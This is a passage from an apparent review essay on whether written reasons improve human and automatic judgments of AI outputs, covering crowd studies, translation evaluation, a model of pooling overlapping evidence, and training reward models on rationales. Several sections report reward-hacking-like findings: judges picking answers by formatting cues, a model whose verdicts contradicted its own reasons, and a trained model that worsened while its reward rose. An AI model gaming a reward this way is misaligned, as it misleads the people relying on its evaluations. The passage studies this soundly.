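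If asking for a reason doubles the price of each judgment, better verdicts can still justify the expense when accuracy rises from 0.65 to 0.80, but not when the judges were already good. Zaidan and colleagues didn't depend on better verdicts because they wanted the highlights themselves. For a company that employs trained annotators to compare AI outputs, better verdicts probably won't justify the expense either, so asking for reasons is worthwhile only if the company has a use for the text.

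Free text has a weaker record than excerpts. According to Kutlu and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2017) asked crowd workers who disagreed about images to justify their labels, and found that this alone didn't make the crowd more accurate. The same review describes a method from 2016 in which workers justified an answer, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their minds. Accuracy rose, but the justifications cost so much that buying more plain labels did better on a fixed budget. (A more selective version, in which only some workers had to argue their case, did beat plain voting.)

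Kutlu and colleagues think excerpts work better because a program can check that the text occurs on the page, which makes workers feel more accountable. They may be right, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The result is awkward for the evaluation of AI outputs, where most rationales are free text.

### Reasons and matters of taste

Asking for reasons can also make a judgment worse. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had about fifty students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Before rating the jams, some of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the students who did not write reasons.

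Wilson and Schooler's explanation was that people often don't know why they like something. When asked for reasons, they give ones that are plausible and easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit. A judge comparing two letters of condolence could do the same. One letter may sound kinder, but the judge may end up voting for the other because "it covers more points" is an easier reason to write.

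In a second experiment, students chose university courses, and some had to say how every piece of information about every course affected them. Their choices also moved away from expert opinion, because the courses came to look more alike. Evaluation forms that ask for a comment on each criterion could have a similar effect. Some of the ties in *PRIMEAPE* may have arisen because the form made annotators weigh so many things separately, though many of the tied responses may really have been equally good.

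Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for taste, since a student who likes the worst-ranked jam isn't making a mistake. A later study by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoids this problem by using the students' own later satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, some of them after writing down what they thought of each one and why. Some weeks later, those who had written reasons were less satisfied with their choice, so giving reasons had done harm by this standard too.

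McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, replicated the effect and found a limit to it. Giving reasons made people worse at judging how appealing advertisements were but better at estimating quantities such as the length of the Amazon. These small experiments with students can't establish how large either effect would be among people who evaluate AI outputs. But the difference between the two tasks fits the search results well, since the answer there was on the page and workers had only to look for it.

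### Experts who mark errors in translations

Machine translation is a closer comparison to AI outputs, because the judges assess generated text and no single answer is right. WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, used to rank its entrants mainly by having people score each translation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-evaluate the leading systems from the 2020 competition in two language pairs. The translators saw whole documents, marked each error, and labelled it by type and severity. A formula then turned the errors into a score, with a major error counting five times as much as most minor ones.

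The professionals' ranking differed substantially from WMT's. They placed every human translation in the test above every machine translation, while WMT's scores had placed some machine translations above some human ones. On this evidence, earlier claims that machines had caught up with human translators depended a good deal on how people had evaluated the translations.

Freitag and colleagues changed both the judges and the task, but they could separate the two effects because they also had professional translators give plain scores from 0 to 6 without marking anything. Those scores also put all the human translations first, and they ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the error marking did. Most of the difference from WMT's ranking therefore seems to have come from who was judging and how much context they had, rather than from the error marking. The marking showed the gap between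 human and machine translations more clearly, and the two methods agreed much less about individual passages than about whole systems.

An operator who only wants a ranking should spend money on competent judges before spending it on explanations. Expertise and explanation may also help with different faults. A professional translator notices when a fluent translation has the wrong meaning, but a judge who can't read the original won't notice this by filling in a form. A form can only make judges use what they already know or look up what they don't.

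WMT has since adopted a compromise called error span annotation, which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues proposed in 2024. WMT made it the main evaluation method that year and kept it in 2025. Judges highlight each error and mark it as minor or major, without naming its type, and then give the translation a score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues found this faster and cheaper than full error marking and about as good for ranking systems. Judges have to look for errors before they choose a score, so the score reflects any effect of that search even if nobody looks at the highlights.

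### From excerpts to open-ended AI outputs

A search worker who copies a sentence about dog adoption has usually shown that the page is relevant. Copying an excerpt from an AI answer shows less. In the Suez example, a judge could copy "opened in 1859" from answer A as a reason to vote for it. The requirement would have made her read the sentence, but she would still have needed to know the right date or look it up to catch the error. Asking judges to give a source for any factual claim might do more for accuracy, but it would take much longer than two seconds.

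Excerpts also work badly for showing that something is missing. Kutlu and colleagues noticed this with irrelevant pages, where no single passage proves that the whole page is irrelevant. Some workers copied text about the page's actual topic, such as an advertisement for Flash Player, and others typed "N/A". Missing content is a common complaint about AI answers. A judge who prefers B because A ignored half the question has nothing in A to copy, and needs a free-text box to explain the preference.

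The size of the gain is even less likely to carry over than its direction. Asking for excerpts helped workers who had been doing little better than if they had always answered "relevant". Visitors to a voting site may be about as careless, though they wrote the prompt themselves and may want to know which answer is better. Trained annotators with written guidelines have less room to improve, and writing a two-sentence justification takes them more effort than copying a passage would. On questions of style or tone, the jam experiments suggest the effect could be negative.

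*HelpSteer3-Preference* and *PRIMEAPE* can't show whether asking for a reason improves the judgment, because they contain no votes without reasons. A direct test would randomly assign judges to vote with no reason, with an excerpt or with free text, and give every group the same pairs of AI answers. It would include both prompts with checkable answers and prompts that are matters of taste, and would count the judges who quit. For the checkable prompts, the researchers could score the verdicts against the facts. For matters of taste, they could ask the same judges again some weeks later, as Wilson and his colleagues did with the posters, and see which group's judges most often repeated their verdicts.

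## Why reasons can be pooled better than verdicts

Written reasons can also help someone combine several judgments of the same pair of answers, because they can show whether the judges relied on the same evidence. Suppose two judges each start at 50%, look up the date of the Suez Canal, and then put the chance that answer B has it right at 70%. If they consulted the same encyclopaedia, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the pooled estimate should stay at 70%. If they consulted unrelated sources, each source multiplies the odds by 7/3, which gives odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%.

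The operator sees "70%, 70%" in both cases. A short note from each judge naming the source would show which case applies.

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a mathematical model of how much reasons add, and designed a scheme for paying people to give them.

### Counting shared information once

In the model, each judge's information consists of small independent pieces, some of which other judges also have. A bare report conveys only the sum of the pieces. The overlap, ρ, is the share of one judge's information that another judge also has. The effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges who would together have the same information as the group.

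The truth pushes each judge's sum up or down by a fixed amount, and random noise with variance σ² comes on top. Averaging *n* independent judges cuts the noise variance to σ²/n. Averaging *t* judges who overlap by ρ cuts it only to σ²(1 + (t − 1)ρ)/t. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges behind *t* bare reports:

N = t / (1 + (t − 1)ρ)

N never exceeds 1/ρ, however large *t* becomes. With an overlap of 0.2, a thousand bare reports carry less information than five independent ones, because averaging doesn't remove errors in the information the judges share.

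Rationales let the reader see the individual pieces and count each one once. The first judge then counts as 1, and the second adds 1 − ρ. How much later judges add depends on a second quantity, α, which lies between 0 and 1 and describes how quickly new information runs out. (It has nothing to do with judgment accuracy, *a*.) Judge number *t* adds (1 − ρ)^(1 + (t − 2)α), and the sum over all judges is

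F = 1 + (1 − ρ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)^(α(t − 1))) / (1 − (1 − ρ)^α)

Suppose all the judges have read the same encyclopaedia entry, and each also knows something none of the others do. Once the reader has accounted for the entry, every new judge still adds something new, so α is close to 0. If instead each judge shares different things with different colleagues, earlier judges will already have mentioned most of what a later judge knows, and α is close to 1. The overlap between any two judges can be the same in both situations. Bare reports are then equally informative in both, and only the rationales differ in value.

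For ρ = 0.2, the formulas give these effective numbers of judges:

| Judges | Bare reports | Explained, α = 1 | Explained, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 10.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.0 | 15.7 |

At α = 0.25, seven explained reports carry more information than any number of unexplained ones. At α = 1, explained reports approach the ceiling of five with fewer reports but never exceed it, so an operator with enough cheap judges could get nearly as much information without reasons.

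The number of bare reports needed to match an explained one also depends on how many judges there are. With two judges, there is little double-counting to remove, and an explained report matches only about 1.1 bare ones. Five explained reports match about 8 bare ones at α = 1 and about 15 at α = 0.25. Reasons add nothing if ρ is 0 or 1, because the judges then share either none or all of their information, and simple rules for combining their reports already work perfectly.

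The right α for evaluating AI outputs isn't obvious. If two short answers differ only in a date, there is little to find, and later judges will probably repeat earlier ones. A long program or a medical answer may contain many separate faults, and judges with different training will notice different ones. Srinivasan and colleagues did not estimate ρ or α from data. An operator could estimate ρ from how strongly judges' reports correlate on items with known answers, but couldn't estimate α from pairwise comparisons of bare reports.

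### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the question has two possible answers, one of them true, and that all judges start from the same prior probability. It also assumes that their information follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), that this information overlaps equally between every pair of judges, and that everyone updates their beliefs without error. The most important assumption is that a rationale reveals every piece of information its writer has. A two-sentence comment will usually reveal only some of that information, so F is an upper limit on what real rationales can achieve.

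The model compares rationales with reported probabilities, which contain more information than votes. A judge who is 95% sure and one who is 55% sure cast the same vote. In this respect, the table understates the advantage of explained reports over plain votes.

The model also leaves out mistakes in reasoning. Its judges always draw the right conclusion from what they know, and a single rationale in the model is no use until the reader has another to compare it with. The note about the Suez Canal was useful on its own because a reader could check it, and that benefit is in addition to any gained by avoiding double-counting.

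Finally, the formulas apply to several judgments of one question, whereas a leaderboard's votes are spread over many prompts. Its voters do not share evidence about a single date, but they may share a taste for long answers, and the operator would have to read the reasons across many prompts to discover that taste.

### Paying people for their reasons

Writing takes effort, so Srinivasan and colleagues also asked what would make a judge do it. In their scheme, judges arrive one at a time and read all earlier reports. Each gives a supervisor a probability and, optionally, a rationale. The supervisor updates her own probability and passes it to the operator. Once the true answer is known, the operator pays each judge according to how much the supervisor's probability improved:

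payment = unit × [ln(new probability of the true answer) − ln(old probability of the true answer)]

Suppose the supervisor thinks B has a 50% chance of being right, and a judge's report raises that to 80%. The judge gains ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 units, if B is right and loses 0.92 units if B is wrong. A judge who believes the probability is 80% gains 0.19 units on average by reporting it, and would expect less from reporting any other figure. The supervisor's own reward depends on the accuracy of her probability after every report, so she also does best by being honest.

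This rewards honest probabilities but not explanations. The judge has read everything that came before, so her probability already takes it into account, and a supervisor who trusts her would adopt that probability. Writing a rationale would take effort and bring her no reward, although later judges would benefit from it.

The supervisor can fix this by committing in advance to ignore any report without a rationale. A judge who writes nothing then leaves the supervisor's probability unchanged and earns nothing. If a judge finds the effort of writing equivalent to losing $1, the operator in the example must set the unit above about $5.20. Under these rules, giving an honest probability with an honest rationale is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to do otherwise.

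The commitment may be hard to keep, because a bare report from a well-informed judge still contains information, and a supervisor who wants to be accurate will be tempted to use it. The payments also don't fully reward honesty, since any rationale that supports the same probability earns the same money. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fixing this by giving each judge a share in the supervisor's later scores, because only a true account of a judge's evidence helps the next judge.

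Some forecasters already work under a simple version of the rule. According to *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* (2024), an online essay, private prediction markets sometimes require a comment before they pay out. A reader replied that rationales take effort to produce, and that numbers alone are useful when they come from a source with a good record.

The larger difficulty is that no later event will settle many comparisons of AI outputs, such as which of two letters of condolence is kinder. For these cases, Srinivasan and colleagues propose ending the process at random, with a small fixed chance after every report, and treating the operator's belief at that moment as the truth. Judges then earn money for moving the operator towards his final belief. Misleading reasons are risky because somebody may refute them before the process ends.

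But this variant pays judges for anticipating the operator's final opinion. If the operator and the later judges all favour polished writing, a judge who argues for the polished letter will do well whether or not it is kinder. Paying judges for agreeing with their peers, which a later section covers, has a similar weakness. Srinivasan and colleagues have not tested either version on people and name experiments as a next step.

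### Reading an opponent's reason

Real judges may fail to recognise a good reason or fall for a bad one. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested how well crowd workers judge reasons in *MicroTalk*, the method mentioned briefly in the last section. The workers read a sentence and decided whether it showed that a certain person had lived in a certain place. The official rules were not intuitive. For example, holding national office counted as evidence of having lived in the country, but working in a city did not count as evidence of having lived there.

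One group of 51 workers only gave answers. Another 116 gave an answer, wrote a justification, read another worker's argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer.

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 59% |
| Answer with a justification, before reading | 66% |
| After reading the opposing argument | 71% |

Seven points of the gain appeared before anyone read an argument, so they reflect the effect of asking for reasons, or possibly careless workers dropping out. The other five came after reading. Both figures might differ elsewhere. The arguments came from workers with good records on the other questions, and Drapeau and colleagues caution that they cannot fully separate the benefit of writing from that of reading.

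In an early prototype, almost as many workers abandoned a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could tell good arguments from bad ones. They chose those whose practice justifications used more complex language than the median, measured by a standard readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they read opposing arguments. The later study described below found little benefit from the same filter, so the filter may not be dependable.

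The complete system asked for justifications only when needed and showed arguments only to workers who disagreed with them. With up to $1.20 to spend on each question, it reached 84% accuracy. Votes without justifications reached 58% by simple majority and 64% when weighted by each worker's estimated reliability. Their accuracy stopped improving after three or four workers because most people made the same mistake.

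Drapeau and colleagues deliberately chose sentences on which crowds do badly, so the result shows what reasons can do when voting fails but doesn't show how often that happens. All twenty sentences also had the same right answer, "true", so anything that made workers more likely to answer "true" would have raised their accuracy, even without better reasoning.

In a follow-up called *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) let workers who disagreed talk to each other in a live chat. In a chat, a worker can ask why the other chose an answer and reply to the explanation, whereas someone writing an argument in advance can only attack the answer in general. On the same twenty sentences and three more, workers who chatted improved by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for workers who read single prewritten arguments.

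Chen and colleagues also used a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where a prewritten argument would have to refute every alternative. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8% when workers chatted, though the test had only 12 workers and no comparison group. Workers had about six discussions each and sometimes repeated what an earlier partner had told them. One person's insight could therefore spread through the group, so agreement among all twelve should not count as twelve independent judgments.

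Live discussion also took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering, and paid workers ten times as much. Chen and colleagues concluded that for ordinary training data, collecting more votes and accepting the errors may be cheaper. They recommend discussion for difficult test questions and high-stakes decisions.

These figures measure accuracy on questions with a right answer. Schaekermann (2018) points out that such studies assume every disagreement can be resolved. Two judges with different tastes in condolence letters may understand each other's reasons perfectly and still disagree.

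### A few discussions against a large crowd

People who talk to each other become less independent, and researchers have often warned that this ruins a crowd's judgment. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* with 5,180 people at a public event. Everyone first wrote down answers to eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

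The average of the whole audience's first answers had about half the error of a typical individual's answer. If all the individual errors had been independent, the average would have had almost no error. Error falls roughly with the square root of the number of independent judges, so averaging 5,180 people's answers was about as accurate as averaging those of four or five independent judges. That is close to the ceiling in the worked example above, though a bias that everyone has produces the same effect as shared information.

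Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four group answers, from twenty people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Counting only the time allowed for answering and discussing, the twenty people spent a combined 27 minutes or so on each question, while the 1,400 spent nearly eight hours. A single group's answer was no better than the average of five people who had not talked, so the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined several groups.

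Answering a second time can't explain the result, because averaging the second answers reduced the error by less than 3% on the questions that nobody discussed. Navajas and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, including following the most confident person. In a laboratory repetition with 100 people, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together. This fits the idea that reasons made the difference, although people's accounts of how they reached a decision aren't always reliable.

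Discussion made opinions more alike within each group but pushed the groups further apart. An operator therefore gains most by keeping groups small and separate. When Navajas and colleagues averaged second answers that each came from a different group, the error was 26% lower than when several came from the same group. These comparisons rest on only four discussed questions, all about quantities, although the size of the crowd makes them look very precise.

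More discussion does not always help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Some read a debate in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite claims, and their accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The starting figure was below 50% partly because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. People who questioned a single AI advocate did not improve. When Carro and colleagues pooled readers' votes and weighted them by stated confidence, accuracy reached 65%.

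Some participants also discussed the claim with each other after reading the debate. Their accuracy had risen from 52% to 63% with the debate and was 62% after the discussion. Under the overlap model, the discussion may not have helped because the participants knew little about the topic and had just read the same debate, so they had hardly any private information to exchange. In the audience experiment, by contrast, one person in a group might have known how tall a storey is and another might have climbed the tower.

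### Reasons exchanged in writing

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange views without meeting. Panellists answer a question separately, a coordinator sends each a summary of the others' answers, and they answer again. In the full version, the summary includes the panellists' reasons. The answers are anonymous so that the loudest or most senior person doesn't decide the outcome.

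*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than simply pooling separate answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. But many of these experiments gave the panellists only averages or ranges, so the total provides little evidence about whether sharing reasons helps.

An earlier experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) is more informative, because it compared panels that received reasons with panels that received only statistics or no feedback. People who read reasons changed their forecasts less readily, but when they did change them, it was usually for the better. A panellist who sees only an average learns that his forecast is unusual, which is a reason to move whether he is right or wrong. If he reads other people's reasons, he can judge whether they justify a change. This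 is encouraging for anyone who wants judges of AI outputs to reconsider without simply joining the majority, though matters of taste, unlike forecasts, have no outcomes to check them against.

### How reasons can mislead

A reason can also persuade people when it contains no information. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions on a five-point scale. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 answers, half of them correct. Because it argued both sides every time, the existence of an argument was no evidence of whether the answer was right. Participants gave 3,000 ratings after reading one or both arguments, and Palta and colleagues compared these with earlier ratings of the same answers made without arguments.

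Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point, while arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers by more than a full point. Even arguments in favour of correct answers lowered those answers' ratings, by 0.26 points on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers become suspicious when someone argues for an answer that is already obvious.

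Subtracting the average rating of the wrong answers from that of the correct ones shows how well people could still tell them apart.

| Arguments shown | Gap, social situations | Gap, general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.94 |
| In favour | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

The gap narrowed in every case, and showing both sides did not restore it. People could judge these common-sense questions without help, so the arguments could do little except create doubt. In the study by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, participants knew little about the topics, and an exchange between two opposing sides helped them. Written reasons therefore seem most useful to judges who lack information that the writer has. A judge who can already see that an answer is rude gains little from an argument that it might not be.

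Skilful writing increases the risk. In another experiment by Drapeau and colleagues, workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading a fellow worker's argument, but 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers. About the same proportion of changes went in the right direction in both cases. Accuracy after reading was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could have been due to chance. If some judges write much better than others, or have an AI system write for them, their reasons may persuade others more than their evidence warrants.

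Judges can also follow each other without being persuaded. Suppose that votes are public and the first two are for A. A third judge has weak evidence for B but assumes the other two knew something and also votes for A. A fourth sees three votes for A and has even more cause to follow. This is called herding, and it means a unanimous vote can reflect the information of only two people. Giving reasons offers some protection, because the fourth judge would see that the third had nothing new to say in favor of A.

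Pressure to agree can cancel that protection. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of an AI model a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had them discuss a claim about it in panels of three. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, copies in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time. People may behave differently, but the result suggests caution about requiring a panel to agree.

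The experiments with crowd workers and with the live audience all collected each person's first answer before showing them anyone else's. An operator can do the same with very little effort, and will then have a record of what each judge thought independently. If the operator keeps only the final verdicts, ten judges who followed one persuasive note will look the same as ten who each found the error themselves.

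## What an automatic judge learns from explained comparisons

Someone who pools judgments can read the rationales and look up a date that one judge mentioned. Companies also use comparisons to train automatic judges, and then the training program has to make use of the text. To test whether it can, researchers train two models on the same human verdicts, one with the rationales and one without. Everyone who gave those verdicts had to write a reason, so any effect of being asked for one is the same for both models, and a difference between them must come from the text.

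### Imitating the justification

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran this test at the chip company Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five paid annotators compared each pair of answers, with no option for a tie, and explained their choice in free text, in about 100 words on average. Wang and colleagues discarded outlying verdicts, as they later did for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, and left out pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or the average verdict was zero. This left 7,118 pairs. The filter may have removed the close cases in which a written reason would have added the most.

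Wang and colleagues trained two models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One learned to write a justification followed by a verdict, imitating the annotators word for word, and the other learned to give only the verdict. They also trained conventional reward models, which score each answer separately. They tested all of these on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

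| What the model produced | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written comparison, before training | 84.0 | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| Justification, then verdict | 88.1 | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict only | 90.0 | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Score, trained on comparisons | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Score, trained on comparisons and ratings | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

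Learning to write justifications lowered the overall score by about two points. More than three quarters of that loss came from the reasoning category, which covers mathematics and programming. On hard chat, the category closest to the training data, the model that wrote justifications scored two points higher. Wang and colleagues report the best of several versions of each model, so a difference of about a point may be luck.

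The annotators had explained their preferences between answers to general questions, and the dataset contained no programming prompts. Training the model to imitate their explanations greatly improved its judgment of difficult conversations but did not improve its judgment of mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by relying on human explanations. They add that a larger dataset, or one with more structured explanations, could give a different result.

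RewardBench itself may account for part of the reasoning gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes it as no longer relevant for the best recent reward models, partly because its correct math answers put the result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading. A model could therefore pick the correct answer by its formatting.

The best score, 94.1, isn't a fair comparison either, because that model also learned from separate ratings of each answer's helpfulness. Score-based models trained on the comparisons alone reached between 91.5 and 92.7, still beating the model that gave only verdicts, although neither design used written explanations. Wang and colleagues suspect that scoring one answer at a time is easier than comparing two.

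Training the judge on up to three justifications per pair, instead of one, raised its overall score from 86.1 to 88.1 and its hard-chat score from 71.7 to 82.2. The extra justifications also roughly tripled the number of training examples, so the gain may have come from the larger training set rather than the variety of reasons.

### Rewarding a model for finding the same faults

For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the Nvidia team collected 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as before, from over 6,400 annotators. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge scientific answers and experience as software engineers to judge code. Their justifications were shorter, at 10 to 50 words.

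*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used these human justifications differently. The paper comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, and its first author is a different Wang. To create the HelpSteer3-Atomic dataset, GPT-5 broke the justifications into lists of separate criticisms, leaving out vague or repeated points. The automatic judge then had to list its own reasons before giving a verdict. Another model compared the two lists and scored each possible match from 0, for a missing or merely general point, to 1, for the same point with the same evidence.

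A program then pairs up the reasons so that the total score is as high as possible, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the model recovers:

RC = (1/N) × (S₁/H₁ + S₂/H₂ + … + S_N/H_N)

Here N is the number of comparisons, S is the best total matching score for a comparison, and H is its number of human reasons. In the Suez example, the fourth judge listed three reasons: A's year is wrong, B answers in one sentence, and A's background is useful but unrequested. Suppose an automatic judge gives two reasons. The first, that A's year is wrong, scores 1. The second, that A is longer than it needs to be, scores 0.5 because it partially matches the third human reason. The automatic judge's consistency on this pair is 1.5/3, or 50%. A single reason saying that A is worse on accuracy, length and relevance could match only one of the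 three human reasons.

The measure doesn't penalize false reasons, so a model could raise its score by listing as many faults as possible. In the evaluation, Wang and colleagues therefore limited every model to the same number of reasons, for example five.

One example compares two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, as judges. A user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters and a message about playing in advance to relieve stress. The human experts preferred answer B and made four criticisms: A left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. Both models also chose B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the four criticisms, but those from o3-mini matched none. It praised B's emoji and clear labels, and accepted B's heading "Under 100 Characters" without counting the characters.

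In this example, both models would get full marks on a test that scored only their verdicts. Across the whole set, o3-mini chose the better answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons.

Wang and colleagues then used the reasons for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several judgments of a pair, a program gives each one a reward, and the model changes so that judgments with higher rewards become more likely. The reward was the product of two parts:

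reward = R × V

V is 1 if the verdict matches the human one and 0 if it doesn't. R depends on how many human reasons the model finds and how early it lists them. For each matching reason, the program calculates the share of reasons up to and including it that match. It adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. If there are three human reasons and the model lists two matching reasons followed by an irrelevant one, R is (1/1 + 2/2)/3, or 0.67. With the irrelevant reason first, R is (1/2 + 2/3)/3, or 0.39. In either case, the reward is zero if the verdict is wrong.

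The multiplication was necessary because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had listed.

For comparison, they trained the same models on V alone, with everything else unchanged. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which contains subtle differences between answers and misleading differences in style, and on JudgeBench, which contains difficult knowledge and reasoning questions.

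| Reward | RM-Bench, 14B model | RM-Bench, 30B model | JudgeBench, 14B model | JudgeBench, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 83.6 | 84.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Verdict and reasons | 86.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Gain | 3.1 | 2.2 | 9.1 | 6.3 |

The labels 14B and 30B give the models' sizes, 14 and 30 billion parameters. The paper summarises the gains as 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench. The largest single improvement was on JudgeBench's programming questions, where the 30B model rose from 76.2 to 95.2. The same model did not improve on mathematics in either test. Software engineers had reviewed the code in the training data, and this pattern fits the idea that the human reasons taught the model something about checking code.

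Training with rewards for reasons raised rationale consistency from 25% to 37%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 21%, even though that model predicted the human verdicts in the training data about as well. After verdict-only training, 62% of the model's reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18% before training. With rewards for reasons, that share fell to almost zero. A model rewarded only for its verdict has no incentive to keep checking details if a simpler cue leads to the same choice often enough.

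Some of the rise to 37% is unsurprising, because training rewarded the judge for matching reasons of this kind. On creative writing, which other annotators judged, consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. The accuracy gains on RM-Bench and JudgeBench are stronger evidence that the text helped, because those tests don't compare reasons.

Wang and colleagues also used each automatic judge to train a model that answers users' prompts. On a creative-writing test, the model scored 62.0 when trained with the verdict-only judge and 69.1 when trained with the judge that had learned from reasons. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping margins of error.

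### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An automatic judge that chooses replies for bad reasons does the most damage when another model learns from its verdicts. Suppose a user writes that a presentation went badly, and the judge prefers a sympathetic reply because the reply uses bullet points. The verdict is right, but a model trained on thousands of such verdicts may learn to write bullet points rather than to be sympathetic.

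Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call this spurious correctness and measure it as

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with the wrong reason / all correct verdicts

A reason counts as wrong if it misses the decisive point in a reference rationale. Gemini 3 Pro wrote these references. For HelpSteer3, it merged the human annotators' reviews into one text. For the other two datasets, which contain no human reasons, it was given the winning answer and wrote a justification for why that answer had won.

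The automatic judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B gave correct verdicts on 74.7% and 74.1% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, respectively. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a separate copy of the same answering model. The reward rose steadily in both cases. On independent tests, however, the copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

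R-Align is a training method that rewards a judge only when both its verdict and its reason are correct. Applied to Qwen3-14B, it reduced spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 29.2%, while verdict-only training increased it to 46.9%. The two methods produced similarly accurate verdicts, at 76.3% and 75.5%.

The answering model gained more than that difference would suggest. Its average score on eight tests was 53.9 before training, 59.4 after training with the verdict-only judge and 61.7 after training with the R-Align judge. Smaller judges gave 57.6 with verdict-only training and 59.7 with R-Align, while an 8B judge with no extra training gave 58.1, so verdict-only training made the smaller judge slightly less effective for training the answering model. R-Align didn't give the better score on every test. With the smaller judges, for instance, it led to a lower score than verdict-only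 training on following precise instructions, and both methods left the answering model worse at competition mathematics than before training.

Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, verdict accuracy correlated weakly with the answering model's later performance (0.22 to 0.38, depending on the dataset). The share of all pairs on which a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reason correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). These figures come from a handful of judges, several of which are versions of the same two models, so the true relationship could be much weaker.

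Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and decided which reasons matched them. It also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness of the models evaluated, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, perhaps partly because it was comparing its own judgments with references it had written. Human annotators who repeated the matching on 53 examples mostly agreed with it. Their agreement supports the accuracy of the matching but doesn't show that the references gave the real reasons for people's preferences.

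Current models also look rather different on the two measures. On HelpSteer3 data, the Qwen team's best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, while Lai and colleagues found that GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, missed the decisive point in just 12% of its correct verdicts. A model can do well on the second measure by naming the most important fault, even if it overlooks several minor ones. The first measure is more useful for judging whether a model can list every fault, but the second may matter more for choosing a judge to train other models.

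Either way, rewarding an automatic judge for matching the annotators' reasons passes on their mistakes. HelpSteer3's filter would have discarded the Suez note. A judge that noticed the wrong date would then have received no reward, because both its verdict and its reason would have differed from the reference.

### Learning from fewer comparisons

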